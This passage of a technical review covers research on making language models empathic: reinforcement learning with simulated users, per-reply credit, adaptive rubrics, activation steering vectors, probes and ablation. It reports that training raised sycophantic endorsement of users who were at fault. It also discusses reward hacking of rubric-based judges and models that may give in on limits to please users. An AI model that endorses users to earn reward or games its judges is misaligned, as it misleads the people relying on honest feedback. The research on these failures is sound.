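d′ = z(endorsement rate, not at fault) − z(endorsement rate, at fault)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The untrained model endorsed 61% of the blameless posters and 34% of the others, so d′ is about 0.69. A model that endorsed 73% and 47% of these groups would have the same d′ but be more lenient with everyone. The trained models changed in roughly this way, and their d′ did not fall.

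The model usually couldn't tell from an opening message what the user secretly wanted, so endorsing everyone a bit more was a good way to raise its average reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related account of training on human preferences, in which agreement becomes more common if agreeable replies earn more reward on average. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly endorsed the users who wanted endorsement, and it endorsed at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault.

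Asking for honesty barely reduced the rise in endorsement. When at-fault posters added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", endorsement rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points without it. These figures are averages across the models trained with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers.

The effect was smaller in the RLVER model that Wang and colleagues released. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, its GRPO version endorsed them 3 to 6 percentage points more often than the model it started from, depending on the judge. Five of the six usable models from empathy-training projects showed some increase under both judges, and Kardia-R1's endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%. These projects differ in data and method, so the comparison can't show that validation-seeking users caused the increase in each case.

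Replacing the simulator with people might not remove the problem. In *What Users Cannot See*, lay readers missed many endorsements, and users can approve of a response more in the moment than they do weeks later. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest checking the mix of users or adding some who reward responses that challenge them. They also tried penalising endorsement directly, but the results varied too much between training runs for them to recommend it.

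### Crediting individual replies

Zhu and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Alibaba, set out to fix GRPO's habit of giving every reply in a conversation the same credit. EIBench is both a test and a training environment. Its simulated users have two scores, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model, and the simulator updates both after each reply. A reply's own reward is half the drop in negative emotion plus half the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. The advantage of each reply is then:

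conversation's advantage + 15 × (reply's reward − average reply's reward)

For example, a conversation might have an advantage of 0.45 and three replies that earned 0.10, −0.04 and 0.06. The average is 0.04, so the replies' advantages are 1.35, −0.75 and 0.75. Training then discourages the second reply, even though the conversation as a whole went better than most. Subtracting the average makes the adjustments within each conversation sum to zero.

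With this method, Qwen3-8B rose from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale where 0 means the user ended up where they started and 100 means a realistic good outcome. Without the credit for individual replies, it reached only −4.9. The model trained with the full method scored +16.6 with a simulator it had not trained on, so most of the gain carried over.

EIBench also includes "Defense" scenarios, in which a user pushes against a limit and the model has to hold it while calming them down. All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues first tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below zero on these. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −21.4 to +0.2. However, the score depends only on how the simulated user feels about the conversation, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model held the limit. A model might avoid a negative score by being tactful or by giving in. Crediting each reply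 identifies more precisely what pleased the user, but success still depends on how the user feels.

### Rubrics that change during the conversation

Huang and colleagues' method, CARE, bases the reward on a rubric instead of the user's mood. A separate model writes a new rubric for each turn, giving weights to cognitive, affective and "proactive" empathy (strengthening the user's ability to move forward) and listing specific criteria under each. An LLM judge scores the reply on the criteria, and the weighted average is the reward. For a user torn over a possible break-up, the weights were 0.40 for cognitive, 0.35 for affective and 0.25 for proactive empathy. On average, affective empathy had the largest weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtook it around the eighth turn.

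The rubric writer learned from about 1,500 example rubrics and then from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. Replacing RLVER's reward with CARE's raised the Sentient Benchmark score from 47 to 91, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge. Fixing the three weights at one third each cut the score to 64, and using the same criteria at every turn cut it to 42. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose among replies from CARE, RLVER and a third method, and they picked CARE's 51.5% of the time.

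A rubric can include criteria that a mood score can't, such as whether a reply clarifies how the user sees a situation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that training on rubrics can fail: the model can exploit the judge's mistakes, or the rubric can leave out something important. The second is the bigger worry here, because CARE's rubrics follow human preferences, and people may prefer a reply that takes their side. Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and advise developers to watch for manipulation and over-reliance.

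Both teams improved on EQ-Bench 3, which they used as an outside test, but these gains don't show whether either refinement avoids undue endorsement. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues ran the benchmark on their own models, scores were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers in training, even though models trained with more of them more often told people at fault that they had done nothing wrong.

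## Adding empathy directions to a model's activations

Activation steering acts only while a model writes, so a developer can adjust the effect or turn it off between replies, whereas fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model permanently. In experiments so far, steering usually raises the targeted quality but tends to change others as well. If a model had separate internal directions for comforting, understanding and asking questions, a developer could raise one without changing the others.

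### From example replies to a vector

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The list passes through a series of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation h. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

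An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Steering relies on the idea that a quality such as empathy corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. To find the direction, researchers have the model read two sets of examples and subtract one average activation from the other:

v = mean activation for high-empathy examples − mean activation for low-empathy examples

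They then add a multiple of v at the same layer while the model writes:

h ← h + λv

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the high-empathy mean is (2, 1) and the low-empathy mean is (1, 3), then v = (2 − 1, 1 − 3) = (1, −2). Adding λv with λ = 0.5 changes an activation of (0, 1) to (0, 1) + (0.5, −1) = (0.5, 0). With λ = −0.5, the same activation becomes (−0.5, 2). The later layers take the altered activation as input, so the change affects which words the model generates.

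The vector includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, even those unrelated to empathy. If the empathic examples are also longer, adding the vector will push the model towards longer replies.

The same λ can also have a large effect with one vector and a small effect with another. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, deal with this by rescaling λ for each vector to the range where it works. They also tried moving every activation to the same position along the direction, instead of pushing each one by the same amount. In the example, the λ that brings (0, 1) level with the high-empathy mean is:

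λ = [(2, 1) − (0, 1)] · v / (v · v) = 2/5 = 0.4

An activation that was already level with the mean wouldn't move at all. The two methods steered about equally well in their tests.

### A vector for each part of EPITOME

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, made separate vectors for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations, the three components that EPITOME scores from 0 to 2. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

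For each component, the researchers took human-written replies from the EPITOME forum data, 100 that scored 1 or 2 and 100 that scored 0. They ran each reply, along with its original post, through each model and recorded the activation at the last token of the reply. They left out very short posts and any that mentioned suicide or self-harm, so the results don't cover people in crisis.

They then tried the vectors at every fourth layer, with λ at −1, 1 and 2. For each setting, the model replied to 200 posts, and a classifier trained on human EPITOME scores rated the replies. The vectors had little effect at layer 3 but could ruin the output at the final layer, where the vector for emotional reactions cut Mistral's score on that component from 1.03 to 0.01. At layer 15, a λ of 1 raised the intended component in all three models, so the researchers used that layer for the rest of the study.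 The same was true at layer 19, so layer 15 probably isn't special beyond being near the middle.

The table shows the effects of two of the vectors at layer 15 with λ = 1. Changes outside the component that a vector was meant to alter are off-target effects.

| Vector added | Model | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Llama | +0.08 | −0.15 | +0.01 |
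| Emotional reactions | Qwen | +0.10 | 0 | +0.115 |
| Emotional reactions | Mistral | +0.12 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Explorations | Llama | −0.225 | −0.06 | +0.57 |
| Explorations | Qwen | −0.015 | −0.02 | +0.12 |
| Explorations | Mistral | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.05 |

The largest gain came from the explorations vector on Llama, which raised the explorations score by 0.57 and lowered the emotional reactions score by 0.225. The classifier almost always scores explorations as 0 or 2, so this gain means that Llama's replies with a probing question rose from roughly 15 to 72 out of 200. On Mistral, the same vector added only about five such replies and lowered the interpretations score by more than it raised the explorations score.

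The emotional reactions vector had small effects on every model. On Llama, it lowered interpretations nearly twice as much as it raised emotional reactions, and on Qwen, it raised explorations slightly more than emotional reactions. The interpretations vector worked better, raising interpretations by 0.16 to 0.35, though it lowered emotional reactions in Llama and Qwen.

Doubling λ usually increased the intended effect, sometimes by a lot. Mistral's gain in explorations, for example, went from 0.05 to 0.68. But stronger steering made Llama worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, was 8.04 without steering, at most 8.40 with λ = 1, and as high as 10.13 with λ = 2.

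### Why the components move together

Ha and colleagues compared the directions of their vectors using cosine similarity:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors for emotional reactions and explorations were nearly at right angles (0.08 to 0.13). The similarity was negative for emotional reactions and interpretations (−0.25 to −0.32) and more negative for explorations and interpretations (−0.45 to −0.53).

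A cosine of −0.5 between the explorations and interpretations directions means that moving an activation one unit along the explorations direction also moves it half a unit backwards along the interpretations direction. In Llama's replies, subtracting the explorations vector raised interpretations by 0.32, as much as adding the interpretations vector did.

A developer therefore can't set the two components independently by adding one vector for each. In principle, adding half a unit of interpretations would cancel the backward movement, but it would also reduce the push towards explorations by a quarter. Ha and colleagues did something similar by removing from each vector whatever the other two could account for, then restoring its original length. On Llama, the trimmed explorations vector kept 84% of its intended effect and the interpretations vector kept 50%, while the emotional reactions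 vector didn't weaken. They report only the intended effects of the trimmed vectors, so it is unclear how much the side effects shrank.

The angles between the vectors don't fully explain the effects of adding them. The explorations and emotional reactions vectors were almost at right angles, yet adding the explorations vector lowered emotional reactions in all three models. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may take the place of sympathetic sentences in the reply.

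Some of the conflict also comes from the example replies. If forum members who ask a question tend to offer less interpretation, the difference between replies with and without questions will include "less interpretation". To check this, Ha and colleagues built new sets of examples for Llama that differed on one component but had identical scores on the other two. The cosine between the explorations and interpretations vectors weakened from −0.41 to −0.14. The explorations vector from the matched examples lowered emotional reactions by 0.05, down from 0.12, and still raised explorations by 0.61, down from 0.68.

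This result comes from a single run on one model, but it is encouraging for developers. It suggests that part of the trade-off comes from how people write on a forum rather than from a limit on what the model can do, so better examples may remove much of it. Other researchers' vectors could have the same problem. For instance, *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) found that a vector for affective empathy lowered interpretations in Qwen and Llama.

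### Less sycophancy, less warmth

Ogasawara and colleagues tried to steer warmth and sycophancy, which developers want to separate. They gave Llama-2-7B multiple-choice questions in which one answer was warmer or more sycophantic than the other, and measured how often the model chose that answer.

| Steering | Sycophantic answers (%) | Warm answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
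| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, with ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separated vectors | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Steering against sycophancy more than halved the model's warmth. Adding the warmth vector at the same time barely helped. The researchers then described each activation in new coordinates, with one axis for each vector, so that they could change one coordinate without changing the other. This recovered some of the warmth, and combining it with their position-setting method brought warmth to 43.0%, still far below its original level.

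Ogasawara and colleagues think that some warmth is inherently tied to sycophancy. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that the warmer model-written answers in their test also tended to be more agreeable. The interference was also one-sided, since more warmth did not increase sycophancy, although sycophancy was already at 85% and had little room to rise.

Separating vectors in this way doesn't always help. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing all its personality vectors to right angles made steering much weaker, so its final method separates only the pairs that overlap strongly. In *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, the same kind of correction removed the geometric overlap but hardly changed the model's behaviour, so putting vectors at right angles evidently doesn't guarantee independent behaviours.

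### What a second judge confirmed

Ha and colleagues built their vectors from EPITOME scores and then measured the results with a classifier trained on EPITOME scores. A vector could therefore score well just by producing the features the classifier responds to. To check for this, they had GPT-5-mini score the replies steered at layer 15 using the original EPITOME instructions.

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the emotional reactions and explorations vectors also raised their target scores in all three models. The explorations gain on Llama was smaller, at 0.27 compared with 0.57 under the other judge. For interpretations, the two judges' scores disagreed even on the unsteered replies.

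| Model | Classifier, unsteered | λ = −1 | λ = 1 | GPT-5-mini, unsteered | λ = −1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.46 | −0.18 | +0.32 | 1.875 | −0.085 | +0.03 |
| Qwen | 0.16 | −0.02 | +0.16 | 1.775 | +0.005 | −0.06 |
| Mistral | 0.24 | −0.08 | +0.35 | 1.75 | +0.065 | +0.085 |

The models rarely showed an understanding of the poster's experience according to the classifier, but nearly always did according to GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's scores were so close to the maximum of 2 that they had little room to rise, which could explain the small gains at λ = 1. They had plenty of room to fall, yet subtracting the vector lowered interpretation scores only in Llama.

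The evidence that steering increased interpretations comes almost entirely from the classifier, which may sometimes count agreement as interpretation. In one of the study's examples, someone had written about lying on the grass on the way home and recommended getting away from electronics. With the interpretations vector added, Mistral's reply began "I completely agree with you" and went on to praise the calming effects of nature. The classifier gave this reply a 2 and the unsteered reply a 0, though the steered reply contains more agreement than insight into how the poster felt. One example can't show how common this is, and the study did not score endorsement.

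No human rated the steered replies. Ha and colleagues say human evaluation is needed before anyone treats the higher scores as evidence of better support. They also say the explorations results may reflect more questions rather than deeper curiosity.

### Prompts changed more than the vectors did

The simplest alternative to steering is prompting. Ha and colleagues told the same models to reflect the person's situation, show understanding and ask one open-ended question. This raised explorations by 1.10 in Llama, 1.66 in Qwen and 1.51 in Mistral, far more than steering with λ = 1 and more than steering with λ = 2. Telling Llama to acknowledge feelings warmly raised its emotional reactions by 0.45, compared with 0.08 for the vector.

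The prompts weren't precise either. Asking for understanding and a question had little or no effect on interpretations, made replies shorter, and lowered emotional reactions in Qwen and Mistral. The researchers wrote only a few prompts and did not tune them, so other wording might work better. For a developer who just wants a chatbot to ask more questions, though, a sentence in the prompt currently looks like the better tool. Steering is useful in experiments because its strength can be adjusted, even below zero, without changing the prompt.

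Ha and colleagues also tested prompts that gave the model a persona. Compared with "You are a person", the prompt "You are a cynical person" lowered emotional reactions by 0.55 in Llama, 0.735 in Qwen and 0.385 in Mistral. "You are an empathetic person" raised Llama's emotional reactions by 0.175 but lowered its interpretations by 0.25. Llama's interpretations rose by 0.48 when the persona was "a black person", but this effect did not appear in the other two models.

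If the vectors captured how a model controls its empathy, these prompts should move its activations along them. To test this, the researchers measured each persona's shift in the average activation at layer 15 and the share of the shift's squared length that lay in the space spanned by the three vectors. For example, if a shift is (3, 4) and the only vector points along the first axis, the share is 3² / (3² + 4²) = 9/25, or 36%. For the personas, the average share was 2.6% to 3.1%, depending on the model.

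This is more than the 0.1% or less that three random directions would capture, but it leaves about 97% of the shift unexplained. Much of that remainder may have nothing to do with empathy, because a persona also affects vocabulary, opinions and style, so the small share doesn't prove that the vectors missed the part responsible for empathy. The emotional reactions direction on its own gives better evidence that they did. Persona prompts often changed the emotional reactions score substantially while hardly moving the activations along that direction, whereas in Llama and Mistral direct steering changed both together.

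Adding a vector may not undo a difference that a prompt created. When Llama played "a black person", its emotional reactions score was about 0.1 lower than when it played "a person". Adding the emotional reactions vector raised both scores, but the gap grew to about 0.2. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode steering vectors.

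### Steering only selected positions

Changing fewer activations might reduce side effects. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (*Steering at the Source*, 2026) suspect that adding a vector to the residual stream disturbs many unrelated features. They identified just three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that govern a model's persona and style. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (*From Passive to Persuasive*, 2025) instead added an empathy vector to Llama-3.1-8B at a layer and tokens they selected.

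They located these positions with a method called attribution patching. It uses short prompts that end just before a telling word. For example, after hearing that floods have destroyed entire villages, a person replies "That's", and the next word should be "devastating" and not something like "fine". The researchers compare a run that favours the fitting word with one that doesn't, and ask how much the fitting word would gain if an activation from the first run replaced its counterpart in the second. Testing every replacement would be slow, so they estimate it:

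effect ≈ (activation in the good run − activation in the bad run) × gradient

The gradient is how quickly the fitting word's advantage changes as an activation changes. The effects were largest in the last 15 tokens of the prompt, at layer 2 for emotional support and layer 3 for sharing one's own feelings. The vectors were added only at those layers and tokens.

These layers are surprisingly early, given that Ha and colleagues found that their vectors had very little effect at layer 3 of a model from the same family. The vectors and strengths differed, but the search method may also be partly responsible. The layers that determine one sympathetic word aren't necessarily the ones that determine how the model supports someone.

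Three annotators rated replies to text-message conversations on five-point scales without knowing how the researchers had produced them.

| Method | Replies rated | Emotional quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at selected positions | 46 | 3.50 | 3.53 |
| Vector at every layer and token | 17 | 2.61 | 2.76 |
| No steering | 13 | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| Supportive prompt | 12 | 2.22 | 2.20 |

The method scored nearly a point higher overall than the unsteered model, but with only 13 unsteered replies, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It scored significantly higher than steering at every layer and than prompting, but both were weak baselines. Steering at every layer meant adding a vector made for one layer to all 32, and the researchers did not compare their method with ordinary steering at a single middle layer. The prompt did worse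 than no intervention, which is odd given how strongly prompts affected the models in Ha and colleagues' study. Chebrolu and colleagues don't say whether they used the instruction-trained version of Llama, and a version without that training might well ignore a prompt.

The automatic measures are poor measures of empathy. One counted words in categories such as "listen", "healing" and "nervousness". The researchers chose the steering strength based on positive sentiment, which rose from 0.50 to 0.92 in trial conversations while perplexity rose from 18 to 55. A cheerful reply to a bereaved person could score well on sentiment. The share of positive replies was about 0.78 both with and without steering, so the vector can't have caused the benefits that the researchers say grew over longer conversations. They based that claim on a comparison with the supportive prompt, where the share was 0.33.

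Choosing the position carefully also didn't limit the model's empathy to appropriate moments. Steering adds the same vector whether someone is describing a disaster or making weekend plans. In one conversation, a person was asked who they were sledding with and answered "My roommates". The steered model expressed delight and added, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." In other cases it repeated its previous message or made up an unrelated story.

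### What human readers notice

A larger human study tested whether people notice changes in steering strength. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama-3-8B towards six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The model wrote texts on 19 subjects, such as a family's day in the 1980s, with the steering strength λ set from 0 to 0.35 at every layer. The 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings of emotional intensity and clarity, both on a scale from 0 to 7. The study measured the emotion in the texts rather than empathy.

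Readers noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. These are their average ratings for the three emotions where clarity suffered as well:

| Target emotion | Intensity, λ = 0 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.35 | Clarity, λ = 0 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.86 | 5.83 | 5.70 | 2.77 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.80 | 5.79 | 5.69 | 4.11 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 3.10 | 5.91 | 5.66 | 4.10 |

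Diallo and colleagues recommend a λ of about 0.15, since the texts stay clear up to that point. But most of the emotional effect came at higher values. At 0.15, readers rated disgust, fear and anger at only about 2 out of 7. The recommendation applies only to steering at every layer, so it can't be compared with the λ of 1 that Ha and colleagues used at a single layer.

Readers also noticed side effects that an automatic emotion classifier mostly missed. As the researchers steered towards anger, readers' ratings of disgust rose from 0.70 to 2.68, nearly as high as their ratings of anger. Steering towards fear also made texts seem sadder. The classifier detected the disgust in the angry texts, but its scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed flat or fell. Its scores for the target emotion followed readers' ratings well, with an average correlation of 0.776 across the six emotions.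 An automatic judge may therefore confirm an intended change fairly well but underestimate side effects, which is a reason to have people rate texts steered with the empathy vectors too.

Steering changed the content of the model's text, although the vectors were meant to change only its style. In the unsteered text about the 1980s, the father works in an office and the family plays board games after a dinner of spaghetti and meatballs. With steering towards anger at λ = 0.2, the parents can't afford a washing machine or new clothes for the children, and the father spends his evenings drinking beer in front of the television. This is harmless in a made-up story, but a steered model could change the facts in the same way when it responds to someone's account of a family quarrel.

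## Why detecting empathy inside a model does not ensure control

Researchers can use an empathy vector both to detect empathy in a model's activations and to steer the model. Detection can be almost perfect, but that doesn't ensure that steering along the same direction will control empathy. Such steering has had mixed results, and some experiments couldn't have shown whether it worked.

### What a probe can and can't show

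A linear probe is a simple classifier. It multiplies an activation h by a direction d and compares the result with a threshold:

score = h · d

If d = (1, −2), the activation (3, 1) scores 1 and the activation (1, 2) scores −3. With a threshold of −1, the probe would label the text that produced (3, 1) empathic and the other text unempathic.

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about empathy, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. Changing the signal that the probe detects may therefore not change how empathetic the model's writing is.

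Models often encode information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that either did or didn't depend on a property such as the tense of a verb, and probes detected the property about equally well in both cases. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and seeing what changes. They found no relation between how well a probe detected a property and how much removing that property affected the model.

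*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a probe that detects whether a statement is true. The researchers split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of features, then compared the features the probe weighted most heavily with those that most affected the model's "True" or "False" answers. Only about 12% overlapped. Removing overlapping features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features weighted heavily only by the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

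Some directions can be used both to detect a property and to control it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction that identifies the language of a text reliably changed the language a model wrote in, although the best layer varied between models. A probe direction is therefore a reasonable candidate for a steering vector, but confirming that it works requires steering the model with it.

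### Near-perfect detection of empathy in action

To build a probe for empathy in action, Cadile had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo write 50 pairs of texts about conflicts between a task and a person in need, including the coin-collecting scenario. In each pair, one text put the person first and the other put the task first. Cadile ran the texts through three small models: Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training. The probe was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text in 35 of the pairs, and Cadile tested it on the other 15.

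The test used AUROC, the chance that a random empathic text scores higher than a random unempathic one. Guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer, the probes reached 1.0 in Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 in Dolphin. With 15 texts of each kind, there are 225 possible comparisons, so 0.996 means one mistake. Cadile chose the best layers using the same 15 pairs, but this hardly matters because 14 of the 15 combinations of model and layer scored above 0.95.

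A bigger problem is that the texts were so easy to tell apart. One prompt asked the writer to put empathy and compassion ahead of efficiency, and the other asked for maximum effectiveness. Texts written to such instructions differ in subject, tone and vocabulary as well as in empathy. Even random directions often separated them. Cadile tried 100, and their AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.24, more than twice what two similar sets of texts would produce. Deleting 41 words such as "compassion" left the Phi-3 probe's score at 1.0. This rules out a simple keyword detector, but a text about winning points would still differ greatly from one about comforting someone.

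Cadile also compared the Phi-3 probe's scores with human empathy scores for 12 texts that Phi-3 had written. The correlation was 0.71, but with so few texts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. On the same texts, the correlation was −0.06 for Qwen's probe and 0.18 for Dolphin's. Cadile attributes this to each model storing empathy in its own coordinates. But each probe must have been applied to its own model's activations, because the three models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Different coordinates would matter only if one model's probe were used on another model. A simpler explanation is that the Qwen and Dolphin probes didn't detect empathy in texts unlike the ones they were built from.

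All 12 texts also got negative scores, with the empathic ones less negative. Cadile remarks that the probe may therefore measure "absence of task focus" rather than the presence of empathy. This matters for steering because a model with more empathy would put the graduate's thank-you cards aside because she was crying, while a model with less task focus might put them aside for anyone, including someone who only mentioned the weather. Nobody has tested this, but an easy test would be to add the vector while a user brings up something trivial.

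### What the steering success rates mean

Cadile then added each probe direction while the models responded to three of the scenarios. Steering succeeded 65.3% of the time in Qwen, 61.7% in Phi-3 and 94.4% in Dolphin.

Dolphin's 94.4% rate covers only steering towards empathy. When Cadile steered the model away from empathy, it produced empty replies, fragments of code and "move move move move". Qwen and Phi-3 stayed coherent in both directions and their rates cover both, so Dolphin's rate isn't comparable with theirs.

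The paper doesn't define success exactly, but the rates appear to be the share of steering strengths that moved the replies the intended way. Qwen's 87.5% in the coin scenario, for example, would be seven of its eight nonzero strengths. If so, a vector with no effect would succeed about half the time. Qwen and Phi-3 both scored exactly 50% on a scenario about suicide. Cadile interprets this as resistance to steering when safety is at stake, but a vector with no effect would produce the same result. Steering with random directions would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Cadile used them only to test detection.

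Cadile suggests that safety training may have kept Qwen coherent. However, the same λ pushed Dolphin far harder, because its activations for the two kinds of text were much closer together.

| Model and layer | Gap between the two kinds of text | Largest λ | Push as a multiple of the gap | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 16 | 12.34 | 20 | 1.6 | 100% |
| Phi-3, layer 12 | 5.20 | 20 | 3.8 | 100% |
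| Phi-3, layer 8 | 2.61 | 20 | 7.7 | 90–100% |
| Dolphin, layer 16 | 1.68 | 10 | 6.0 | 30–50% |
| Dolphin, layer 12 | 0.99 | 10 | 10.1 | 30–50% |

This can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3 remained coherent at layer 8 under a push of 7.7 times the gap, and Dolphin broke down in only one direction. But it still makes the comparison between Qwen and Dolphin weak evidence about safety training.

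### Comparing a vector with random directions

Jisun was much more careful about what counted as control. Jisun tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, building one vector for affective empathy, based on EPITOME's emotional reactions, and one for cognitive empathy, based on its interpretations. Probes detected both kinds of empathy in all three models, even after Jisun subtracted what a separate measure of surface wording could predict.

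Jisun then steered replies to 50 prompts, 40 of them emotional. Any large enough push changes what a model writes, so a changed reply doesn't show that a vector controls empathy. Testing that requires comparing the vector with random directions of the same length. In the first comparison, the empathy vectors changed the text far more than random directions did, but they were also longer. When Jisun matched the lengths, random directions changed the text about as much as the cognitive vector did.

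The affective vector passed this test in both Qwen and Llama, where it raised the affective score more than any of 12 random directions of the same length. In Qwen, it raised the score by 0.29 on EPITOME's scale from 0 to 2, while the random directions raised it by 0.016 on average. To show how large the gains are, Jisun compared them with the natural gap, which is how much higher each model's ordinary replies score on emotional prompts than on neutral ones.

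| Model | Gain in affective score | Natural gap | Gain as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

Qwen's 26% is the size of the gain from steering relative to the gap between a cold reply and a warm one. It doesn't mean that steering moved cold replies a quarter of the way to warm ones, because nearly all of the gain came from emotional prompts, where the model was already writing its warmest replies and steering made them warmer still.

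The other two gains are doubtful. Llama's appeared only at layer 10, where the vector was more mixed up with surface wording, and disappeared at the layer Jisun chose to avoid this problem. Gemma's was too small to matter in practice, and stronger steering didn't increase it.

Even Qwen's gain was measured by a classifier trained on the same kind of labels as the vector. Jisun points out that this classifier can't distinguish more empathy from more emotional language. GPT-4o, as a second judge, also gave the steered replies higher affective scores, but a third judge, from Moonshot AI, did not.

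### Six readers who failed their own test

To see whether people noticed a difference, Jisun asked six volunteers to compare eight pairs of Qwen replies, with one steered reply in each pair. They preferred the unsteered reply 16 times and the steered reply 13 times, and called the pair equal 19 times.

This result can't show that steering made no difference to readers, because the same volunteers also missed differences that were put there on purpose. They had compared pairs that Jisun had written so that one reply was clearly warmer or showed more understanding. They picked the warmer reply in 23 of 42 choices and the more understanding one in 21 of 47, about what they would have got by guessing.

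Jisun is therefore right to treat the effect on readers as unknown. The failure means either that the handmade pairs were poor or that other people hardly notice differences in warmth that seem obvious to a researcher. If people hardly notice them, a gain of 0.29 on a classifier may matter little to users. A larger panel with some training would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Removing a direction

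Adding a vector tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour. Ablation, which means removing a direction from the activations, tests whether the model needs it. If d has length 1, the calculation is:

h ← h − (h · d) d

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Jisun did this at every layer and token, and compared the results with those from removing random directions.

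In Llama and Qwen, ablation had no large effect, but Jisun used only 15 prompts for these models and could have missed an effect smaller than about one point on a seven-point scale. In Gemma, removing the cognitive direction lowered GPT-4o's cognitive score by 0.40 points across 50 prompts. It also shortened the replies from about 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o tends to give longer replies higher scores. After adjusting for length and for differences between prompts, the drop shrank to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant.

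By contrast, the EPITOME classifier's cognitive score for Gemma fell by about 0.20, and adjusting for length made almost no difference. Gemma may well need this direction to write replies that show understanding, even though adding more of it produced no measurable gain.

### Why a flat result can be unmeasurable

Adding the cognitive vector left the cognitive scores flat in all three models. Jisun doesn't conclude that the vector had no effect, because the scores might not have reflected an effect.

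Researchers can check an instrument with a positive control, which tests whether it registers a difference they already know exists. Jisun used replies to emotional and neutral prompts, which should differ a lot. On affective empathy, scores from the classifier and both language-model judges clearly separated the two kinds of reply. On cognitive empathy, GPT-4o's scores separated them for all three models, the Moonshot judge's only for Gemma, and the classifier's only for Llama and Gemma. The classifier's average scores for Qwen's two kinds of reply were practically identical, so its flat line for Qwen can't show whether cognitive empathy changed.

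A harder check used 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair opened and closed with the same sympathetic words, but between them one named the person's particular experience while the other was generic. The classifier ranked 11 of the 16 pairs correctly, which could easily be luck. That is a problem even for Llama and Gemma, because steering would probably produce differences of about this size.

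Part of the reason is that the classifier barely uses the middle of its scale. When Jisun tested it on 617 replies that people had scored, it never gave a 1 for interpretations. People had given only 23 of the replies a 1, so the classifier could be right 82% of the time while scoring every reply 0 or 2.

A judge this coarse can miss a real improvement. Suppose five replies have true levels of understanding of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.3 and 1.5, and the judge gives 2 to anything above 1 and 0 to everything else. The scores are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2, with an average of 0.8. If steering improves every reply by 0.3, the true average rises from 0.8 to 1.1, but the average score stays at 0.8 because no additional reply rises above 1. The scores can also exaggerate an improvement. If the third reply had started at 0.8, steering would have raised it above 1, and the average score would have risen by 0.4 when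 the real improvement was 0.3.

Jisun's classifier isn't quite this coarse, because its final score accounts for its confidence in each level. It also detected the drop of 0.20 when Gemma's cognitive direction was removed. The flat result is therefore evidence against a large effect in Llama and Gemma, but it can't rule out a small one, which is why Jisun calls the effect unmeasurable.

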